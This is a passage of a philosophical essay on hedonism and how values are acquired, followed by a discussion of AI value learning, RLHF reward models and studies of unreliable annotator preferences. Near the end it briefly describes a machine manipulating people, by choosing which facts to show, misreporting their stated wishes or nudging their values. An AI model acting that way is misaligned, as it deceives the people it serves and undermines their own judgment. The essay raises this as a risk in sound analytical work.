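A better hedonist reply to this result is that even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should pick the real life, because Boris loses no pleasure and there is a 5% chance that reality is worth something. Many of the 73 may have thought that reality mattered only a little, or only that it might matter. Together, the surveys suggest that most people give reality some weight and pleasure much more.

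The philosopher Matthew Silverstein defends hedonism differently. He argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. This could be true, since people who track what is happening usually do better and feel better. But it only explains where the desire came from. A woman who refuses the experience machine because of this desire still wants reality, and would give up pleasure to have it.

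### Wishes for after one's death

In the experience machine thought experiment, a person who refuses to plug in gives up pleasure she could have had. Wishes about what happens after death are harder for a hedonist to explain, because the person won't be alive to feel the outcome.

Suppose a dying woman can provide well for her daughter but spend her last day believing the plan failed, or leave her daughter penniless and spend that day believing her daughter is rich. Many parents would choose the first. A hedonist can say that abandoning the daughter feels worse at the moment of choosing. But a woman who chooses the first isn't trying to get a good feeling, because the second would have given her a happier last day. In this she is like the mother in Yudkowsky's example, who dies saving her son from a truck.

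A hedonist about what is worth wanting can more easily reply that the daughter's pleasure counts too. This justifies the mother's choice without giving any value to what a dead person wanted. The reply doesn't work for wishes that affect nobody's feelings. If a man's friend promises to scatter his ashes at sea but secretly puts them in a bin, a hedonist has to say that nothing of value is lost. The hedonist can add that it is useful for people to feel bound by such promises, which would explain why the friend's behaviour seems wrong.

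Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, ties value closely to pleasure but holds that something can be good for a living person even if she never experiences it. He imagines an earnest young violinist who would be delighted to have an attentive audience. The guests at a party listen closely, but she is too absorbed in playing to notice and never finds out. Pallies thinks their attention is still very good for her. On his theory, if someone is disposed to take pleasure in something, that thing is itself good for her, in addition to any pleasure she gets from it.

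His theory could explain why it matters to the man where his ashes end up, if he took pleasure in the thought of the sea. But the man no longer exists when his friend reaches the bin, whereas the violinist is alive while people listen. Anyone who extends the theory to the man has to say when he was harmed. One possible answer is that he was worse off while he was alive, because his wish was going to fail.

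### Values that people reason their way into

People also adopt values because of an argument. A man who loves dogs but has never felt anything for a hen reads that hens can suffer as dogs do. He can't find a difference that would justify ignoring the hens, so he stops buying cheap eggs. A hedonist can easily explain this case, since the argument begins with pain the man already thinks is bad and extends his concern to more animals.

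Suppose a juror comes to believe that a guilty man should go free because the police broke into his house illegally. Her belief is harder to explain by pleasure and pain, since she may feel nothing but anger at his release. A hedonist can say that courts prevent more suffering overall by enforcing limits on the police. That may be a good reason for the limits, but the juror's own reason may be that even a guilty person has a right to a fair trial. If Carruthers is right, her new belief could also make the thought of convicting him feel bad. Feeling would then help to move her, but only after reasoning had changed her belief.

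Pallies gives an example that favours the hedonist. As a child, Eva accepted her parents' view that it is better to walk to work through the park than through the city. She still thinks the park route is good for her, but takes no pleasure in it. If she gradually lost this belief and forgot she had ever held it, she wouldn't seem any worse off. Pallies concludes that approving of something doesn't make it good for you if you are not disposed to enjoy it.

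This seems right about Eva, but the juror thinks that the man has a right to be released, not that his release is good for *her*. Pallies's example is about a person's own well-being, and people value many things for other reasons.

### Learning to love classical music

In "Aspiration", an episode of the podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, the philosopher Agnes Callard tells the economist Robin Hanson that aspiration is the process of rationally acquiring a new intrinsic value, one that the person pursuing it can't yet appreciate. Someone who tries to enjoy exercise because it will keep her healthy already values health, so Callard calls that self-cultivation rather than aspiration. She calls it ambition when someone works for years to get rich and already knows why he wants money.

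Callard's example is a person who suspects there is something valuable in classical music that he can't hear yet. When he plays recordings, he tries to like them by attending to what might be good about them, rather than just waiting to see whether he likes them. She compares this to learning mathematics, which also takes more than sitting in the classroom.

Hanson replies that people like this discover what they already liked. Someone who thinks he hates mushrooms enjoys a lasagne, then a sauce, and then learns that both contained mushrooms. He would have liked them twelve years earlier if he had tasted them. A hedonist can likewise say that the listener has always wanted pleasure and is finding out that Schubert provides it.

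Callard answers that one could equally say a student who learns some geometry was always the sort of person who would believe it. That is true in a weak sense, but the student still had to learn it. This fairly answers Hanson's point about hidden potential, though a hedonist could accept it and say that the listener has learned a new way to get pleasure.

We could find out what the listener wants by seeing when he stops trying to hear more in the music. Suppose that after a month he enjoys Schubert as background music, as much as he has ever enjoyed any music. If he wanted only pleasure, he might well stop then. If he keeps listening because he thinks he is still missing something in the music, he wanted more than pleasure. Even if he ends up enjoying the music more, that wouldn't show that enjoyment had been his aim.

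Aspiration doesn't show that people can acquire values without feeling anything. Callard accepts that the sounds of music have to affect the listener, and that it would be very hard to come to appreciate mushrooms without tasting them. But the listener may start with little more than a faint sense of something good and trust in people who love the music. She also warns that trying can go wrong, as when someone keeps trying to fall in love with a person without success.

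### Petersen's regress

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, sets out an argument that makes Hanson's objection more precise. He is interested in machines, but the argument applies equally to people:

1. Learning isn't just any change for the better. A blow to the head might improve someone's values, but she wouldn't have learned them.
2. To learn, she must correct something because it falls short of a standard.
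3. If she corrects a value against a further standard, she was treating that value as a means to meeting the standard.
4. So the standard was her real final value, and she hasn't learned a new one.

Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, seems to give up one final value, hoarding wealth, and learn another, spreading good cheer. But we could also say that he always wanted to be happy and had been wrong about what would make him happy. A hedonist would prefer this second description, and could describe Callard's listener in the same way.

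Petersen's solution is that a final value can be vague. If Scrooge wants happiness but has little idea what it consists of, he can learn a good deal about his final value by making it more specific. He does this by looking for *coherence*, which means adjusting his beliefs and desires until they fit together as well as possible, without treating any as beyond revision. Petersen compares coherence to a wedding seating plan, where the hosts try to put friends together and keep enemies apart.

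The vague value comes from a blend of simpler ones. Petersen compares this with perception. A frog that could see only a dark moving spot might be responding to the spot. If it could also use warmth, smell and sound, it would make more sense to say it was responding to a fly. In the same way, the many things people find rewarding, such as food, sex and caring for children, may together point to something like happiness, though none of them would do so alone.

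He illustrates the blending with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored ten objectives. Petersen invents scores for three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |

Columbia has the higher unweighted total. If research counts for 50%, comfort for 30% and culture for 20%, Harvard wins by 6.7 to 6.1. With weights of 30%, 30% and 40%, Columbia wins by 6.9 to 6.1. Petersen thinks the choice of weights can't be entirely arbitrary, because people agonise over such decisions as if one answer were better. He takes this as a sign that there is a further value, like happiness, for them to get right. The real Raiffas also checked their calculation against their feelings. They treated the decision as settled, without making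 it formal, and watched how they slept for a week.

Petersen's proposal explains how someone can learn about a final value, but it doesn't quite escape the regress. He concedes that if coherence guides all the corrections, then maximal coherence may be the agent's true, fixed and unlearnable final goal. This concession seems unnecessary. A scientist revises her theories so that they fit together and fit her data, but her theories are about planets and cells, not coherence. Likewise, a woman can adjust her values until they fit together without wanting health for the sake of coherence. Step 3 of the regress leaves out the possibility that values can be revised by a standard without being a means to it.

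Coherence alone also can't explain why Scrooge *learned* something, because he could have made his values fit together by caring even less about other people. Petersen describes people who decide that they never wanted the grapes they can't reach, and calls this "thinkful wishing". Scrooge's change counts as learning rather than thinkful wishing only if he gives weight to particular experiences, such as his grief at seeing his lonely childhood again. Petersen agrees that coherence needs material to work on, and he admits that nobody knows which simple values, in what mixture, would produce a good complex one, which he calls the recipe problem.

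The Raiffas' difficulty doesn't show that there is one further value either. One job could be better overall because it balances research, comfort and culture better, even if there is no fourth thing that all three produce. And even if all the simple values were pleasures and pains, the blend could be about something else, just as the frog's sensations together are about a fly.

### From where a value began to what is worth wanting

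Ayn Rand starts from pleasure and pain but doesn't arrive at hedonism. In *The Objectivist Ethics* she argues that people first become aware of good and bad through bodily pleasure and pain. She treats these feelings as signals, and points out that children born unable to feel pain rarely live long, because nothing warns them that they are injured. But her *standard* of value is the organism's life, so pleasure is a sign that things are going well, and it can be misleading, as when someone enjoys a drug that is killing him.

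Rand needs a separate argument for making life the standard of value. A patient in agony may reasonably prefer a shorter life with less pain, and the pain matters to her even if it no longer warns her of anything useful. Still, Rand's view shows that someone can accept that values begin with pleasure and pain but deny that pleasure is the standard for judging them.

The philosopher Justin Garson draws a similar distinction in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2015). *Inferential hedonism* is the view that a person's ultimate desires are only about her own pleasure and pain. *Reinforcement hedonism* is the view that her ultimate desires can be about anything, but gain or lose strength only through their association with pleasure and pain. Garson suggests accepting reinforcement hedonism and rejecting inferential hedonism. For example, a girl might come to care about her brother because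 playing with him was fun, and now want him to be well whether or not that gives her pleasure.

To get from the history of values to hedonism about what is worth wanting, a hedonist needs something like this:

1. People acquire all their values through pleasure and pain.
2. If people acquire a value through pleasure and pain, its object is worth wanting only as far as it brings pleasure or prevents pain.
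3. So only pleasure and the absence of pain are worth wanting for their own sake.

Step 1 is probably too strong, as children's norms and the rats' taste for salt suggest. Even if it were true, it wouldn't support step 2, which the conclusion also needs. People learn about stars through visual experiences, but it doesn't follow that stars are experiences or that they matter only for how they look.

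Mill's own examples count against step 2. On his account, people come to love money and virtue by the same route, yet most of us think the miser has made a mistake and the virtuous person hasn't. Mill also distinguishes the two values, but by their effects rather than their history. He says the love of money often makes people harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes them a blessing.

A hedonist might defend step 2 by arguing that the history of our other values discredits them. If someone loves money only because of an old association with sweets, perhaps he has no reason to love it now. But pleasure has a history too. People evolved to enjoy sugar and sex because these helped their ancestors reproduce. The hedonist has to explain why such a history discredits the love of virtue but not the love of pleasure. If he answers that introspection shows that pleasure is good, he still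 has to show that nothing else is good.

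## What does the distinction mean for machines that learn human values?

Some AI researchers work on *value learning*, in which a machine works out what people value so that programmers don't have to write it all down. The machine can observe what people do and say, for example when they buy aspirin or rate one answer above another. Most of this behaviour expresses constructed judgments, and the machine has to infer from them what people built them from.

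### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward and the program learns how to act. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program observes how somebody acts and infers which rewards would explain her behaviour, assuming that she is fairly good at getting what she wants.

The same behaviour usually fits several explanations. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Suppose the program already thinks there is only a 5% chance that he wants anchovies and a 95% chance that he wants tuna. If he wants anchovies, he will take this can half the time, and if he wants tuna, he will take it by mistake 5% of the time. The probability that he wants anchovies is then

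0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34

The program should therefore still think that Ben has probably made a mistake.

People can also act against their own wishes even when they understand the situation. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the tray they *didn't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway. A program that assumed they were good at getting what they wanted would infer that they preferred fewer treats.

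Chatbot developers rely heavily on people's comparisons, in a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Workers known as annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate program, the *reward model*, learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices. The usual formula is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

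If A scores 2 and B scores 1, annotators should choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

Only the differences between these scores matter in the formula, so developers could subtract 10 from every score without changing any prediction. A program needn't feel pain when its score is −5 or pleasure when its score rises to 5. Showing that a program feels its reward would require evidence besides the score.

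### Mistaking aspirin for a basic good

Suppose a program observes the woman with headaches for a month and often records her taking aspirin. When her head hurts, a tablet is worth 4.5 to her. If the program treats aspirin as rewarding in itself and stores 4.5 as its value, it will offer her tablets even on mornings when she feels fine and they would give her only a bitter taste.

The program will also miss other remedies. Suppose a nap in a dark room would lower the probability of a lasting headache from 0.8 to 0.2. The nap would be worth −10 × (0.2 − 0.8) = +6 to her, more than the aspirin. But the program has no data on her taking naps, and nothing it has learned about aspirin would lead it to suggest one.

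Programmers could prevent the unwanted offers by making the reward depend on the situation, so that aspirin counts as rewarding only when her head hurts. The program would then predict very well when she takes aspirin, but it would still have no basis for suggesting a nap. It needs to test the alternative explanation that she dislikes headaches and believes aspirin relieves them. Evidence for this explanation could include her taking ibuprofen when the aspirin runs out, or throwing the aspirin away after reading that it has expired.

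De Font-Reaulx makes the same point about Miriam's flu vaccination. A program that observes her getting the injection might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and it would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu. He partly blames the habit of representing values as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. These numbers can represent that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu.

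He also thinks researchers confuse reward with the value function, a learner's estimate of the total reward to expect. Miriam's choice shows that she expects good things to follow from the vaccination, and that expectation is part of her value function. Inverse reinforcement learning can still handle this case if the program has a model of what vaccines do, because it can then attach the reward to being free of flu and treat the injection as a means. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the basic tools for this.

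### A scorpion in the bedroom

People's actions reveal only a small part of what they care about, so even a program that interpreted every action correctly could be wrong about the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalization problem*. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had to run away from one, so nobody could learn this by watching him.

The problem gets worse as programs become more powerful. Choosing someone's next song takes information about their taste in music, but a program that could change a whole society would need information about what people think of outcomes that have never happened. Statistics can fill some of the gaps, as when Spotify uses someone's listening history and data on other listeners to predict whether they will like an unfamiliar band. But this method needs precedents, and there are none for a new technology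 or a new kind of catastrophe.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that programs infer values from other values. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably values his health. If a sting is worth −50 to the cousin and the scorpion raises the probability of a sting from 0 to 0.1, the scorpion's Impact is −5. A program could work this out without observing him near a scorpion.

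Programs could also reason in the other direction. If Miriam goes to get vaccinated, a program can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. It could then predict that she would welcome a new nasal spray that protected her better. Similarly, if the woman takes aspirin, a program could infer that she dislikes headaches and predict that she would also value the nap.

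This is a good account of how people guess what strangers want. De Font-Reaulx argues for it but doesn't test a program that uses it. He thinks neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the idea that people calculate expected value, but Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain usually scores its options, which suggests the question is less settled than he thinks. A program might still predict people's values well by calculating them, even if people reach them in some other way.

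De Font-Reaulx raises a further problem about false beliefs. Suppose a man enjoys smoking, at +5, and believes it raises his probability of serious lung disease by only 0.01. If the disease is worth −100 to him, he should value smoking at 5 − 1 = +4. If smoking actually raises the probability by 0.15, he should value it at 5 − 15 = −10. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help the man get what he wants or what he would want if he knew the facts.

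A machine could often avoid this choice by telling him the facts. If he didn't believe them, it would still have to decide whether to buy him cigarettes. But having learned why he smokes, and not only that he likes cigarettes, would at least let it detect that something was wrong.

### Which values are basic?

The value formula can't produce any values until someone fills in r(o), what each outcome is worth in itself. For example, a program that reasoned only from health would give a harmless spider in the bedroom a value of about 0. Many people would still dislike having it there, and the program couldn't infer this from their other values.

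Health is a harder case. A program that assumes health is only a means to feeling well might offer a seriously ill woman a drug that hides her symptoms without treating the disease. One that assumes health is valuable in itself might press treatment on a dying patient who would rather be comfortable. Most of what healthy people do fits either assumption, because being well and feeling well usually go together.

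In his 2016 paper, Sotala complained that proposals for value learning lacked a satisfactory definition of human values. He suggested that values are concepts covering situations in which a person has received rewards. In his view, these concepts come to feel good or bad, and the feelings store at least part of the brain's value function. To learn someone's values, a machine would first map what rewards her, such as food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use these to rank outcomes.

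He found some support in a program that DeepMind had trained to play 49 Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the program formed similar representations of screens that looked different but had similar expected rewards. So a program can learn to group situations by expected reward, although a group of game screens is much simpler than a concept like health.

Sotala also suggests a way to tell intrinsic values from instrumental ones. If people value something intrinsically, they keep valuing it even after it stops leading to the reward that first made them value it. Mill's miser values money in this way, since he would still want it if he had nothing to spend it on. The woman values her aspirin only instrumentally, because she would stop wanting the tablets once she learned they were chalk. A machine could look for cases where something has already stopped leading to its original reward, but for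 health these would be rare.

The proposal has other gaps, most of which Sotala acknowledges. He focuses on what people like and sets aside what they merely want. He suspects that wanting without liking is closer to compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. The framework doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse, as an addict may, and it is too vague to make new predictions. It would also have to include innate responses to bodily needs. A machine that relied only on past rewards would have wrongly predicted that rats newly short of salt would avoid the salt lever.

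### Do people have stable preferences to report?

When asked what they value, people may make up an answer on the spot, as they seem to when they price bets, so asking them may be no easier than interpreting their behaviour. Recent experiments test whether people also make up the judgments that developers use to train AI.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them and how many years of life they would gain. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs each over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

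When people chose between the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Tossing a coin each time would give a rate of about 35%, so their answers were far from random. AI models trained on individuals' choices made more errors for people whose answers changed more often. In one comparison, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

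Keswani and colleagues also found that some people relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. These people may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A machine should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but people's choices could look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why preferences change, and call for data on people's reasons.

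Some ratings may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing collections of ratings for inconsistencies. In one, they found 44 cases where an annotator rated the identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. In another case, an annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

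They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the annotator had no real opinion, and 14 (32%) as preferences constructed on the spot. The sample is small and was chosen for its inconsistency, so we can't infer from it how common either problem is among all ratings. The classification also depends partly on what the annotators were rating. The researchers count inconsistent ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because they see no plausible basis for a preference about one.

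Their other analysis uses 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. These figures come from only three pairs of prompts.

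Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency isn't just random noise that cancels out. But an annotator who rates nearly everything at 100 looks consistent even if she hardly reads the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering or weighting annotators by consistency may not produce better reward models.

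Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. Each of 50 people compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. Four times, they were asked to explain their choice but were shown the response they had rejected. They didn't point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

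People missed the swap partly because they saw only one response when asked for reasons, and 40% showed some sign of awareness. The swap casts doubt on their explanations, but it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong, because it came after they had chosen. Keswani and colleagues want machines to learn from people's reasons, but some people will invent reasons for a choice they never made.

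Wu also tested how much unreliable choices would matter by reversing some of the annotators' choices in a standard dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Reversing about 16% of the choices halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses in a small reward model. Halving the gap in a larger model required reversing about 33%. Reversing 10% lowered the small model's accuracy at predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points, so a routine accuracy check could easily miss the damage.

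When half the choices were reversed, the labels carried no information. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses was then no better than picking one at random, but the top score from the faulty reward model still rose as the number of responses increased. This is an extreme case, and Keswani's participants were much more stable. Even so, a high score from a reward model doesn't show that the model has learned what people value.

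### Should machines aim at feelings or at people's view of themselves?

If people's choices are unreliable evidence of their values, a machine might aim at what underlies those choices. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley suggests valence, which he thinks scientists could in principle observe in the brain. Roughly, he counts a machine as aligned with a person if it ranks possible states of the world in the same order as her combined valence signals would. He accepts that no brain could calculate the complete ranking, because there are too many possible states.

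A reader objected that people aren't trying to maximise valence, even if valence shaped their preferences. Most people don't want a machine to drug them to produce a pleasant brain signal, though they might if they had grown up on a sort of super-heroin. The reader argued that their refusal is a real preference, and that a machine would have to study their behaviour to discover it, with all the usual problems of inferring preferences from behaviour.

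Worley replied that observing neurons is very different from observing behaviour, and that a machine with a detailed model of the brain would need weaker assumptions about what people value. Even if that is true, the machine still needs a way to choose which valence to use. Suppose a woman feels −8 when she imagines taking heroin but would feel +9 while taking it. If the machine uses the +9, it will give her heroin. If it uses the −8, it will respect her refusal, but it will also rely on her other imagined feelings, and people often predict their feelings badly.

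If people treat reward as evidence about their values, as Wentworth and Lorell think, a machine could help them improve their estimates of them instead of trying to maximise the reward. If a man decided that the rush from a drug was misleading, the machine could take that into account. It would also have a reason to tell him about long-term effects or let him try something before he committed to it.

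The main objection, which follows from Byrnes's doubts about reflection, is that the man's estimate may never settle. Sotala also thinks that the order in which someone considers moral dilemmas could affect their conclusions. A machine that chose which facts to show the man, and when, could therefore influence the values it was supposed to learn.

Experiments suggest this worry is realistic. Wu cites studies in which researchers secretly reversed people's choices of faces or their political attitudes, and the reversals influenced later choices of faces and voting intentions. A machine could likewise change what someone wants by misreporting what he said he wanted, and he would then agree with its predictions.

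### A machine with no concept of health

Whichever target a machine aims at, it has to describe the world in some set of concepts, which computer scientists call its *ontology*. Constantin points out that values depend on these concepts. People can't prioritize civil rights without the idea of civil rights, or want to explore other planets before learning that other planets exist. A machine whose concepts differed from ours might have none that corresponds to "health".

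Suppose a machine describes people only by measurements such as temperature and heart rate. Its programmers link the value the woman places on health to the closest measurement, a normal temperature. The machine then classifies her as healthy when she has a hangover, because her temperature is normal, and as cured of flu when aspirin brings her fever down, although she still has the virus.

The same thing can happen when a machine learns a new model of the world. If its goals refer to objects in the old model, it can't use them in the new one until it translates them. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits Peter de Blanc with first defining this problem in 2011. Pärnpuu compares the agent to a devout Christian who loses her faith. She may still want to help the poor, but she has to find a reason that doesn't depend on the Bible.

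Pärnpuu argues that this is several problems. A new model may describe the same things in more detail, as when physicists discovered particles smaller than atoms. Concepts may also mean different things in a different context, and a goal may turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. Health is probably the clearest example of the problem of detail, since a machine might have thousands of measurements of someone's body and no obvious way to tell which combinations count as healthy.

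Felt values could help a machine build a rough concept of illness. If it could recognise when someone feels dreadful, it could look for the measurements that accompany that feeling. But it would need to predict future harm to include raised blood pressure in the concept, and it would miss whatever people value in health apart from how they feel.

Constantin also proposes a rule for deciding whether to change an ontology. A person should use her present concepts to predict what she would do after the change, and judge the results by her present values. Under this rule, she would refuse a pill that turned her into a sociopath, even though she would afterwards be glad not to care about other people. A machine that followed it would have a reason not to replace "health" with something easier to achieve.

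The rule can also block improvements. A man who cares nothing for hens would have no reason to adopt a concept of animal suffering that included them, since it would only make his eggs more expensive. He might later be glad he had adopted it, but under the rule he must ignore that, just as the woman must ignore how she would feel after the pill. And if the present standard never changes, Petersen's regress could also arise, since everything the agent learns could be just a means to meeting that standard.

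A machine that serves people should go by their present values, not its own. Sotala suggests that the machine should check whether a person would approve, by her existing values, of what it plans to do, including any change to her mind. He also considers letting it nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, as long as their existing values allow it. Someone might approve of every small nudge and still end up with values that she would have rejected at the beginning. Judging each change by her original values would prevent this, but it would also prevent her from gradually changing her mind for good reasons.

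Knowing why people hold a value can make such changes easier to judge. Sotala's example is American law, which traditionally held that a landowner owned all the air above his land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because it took little away from landowners while making air travel possible. A machine that had learned only that landowners wanted to control the air above their land, and not why, might have blocked air travel.
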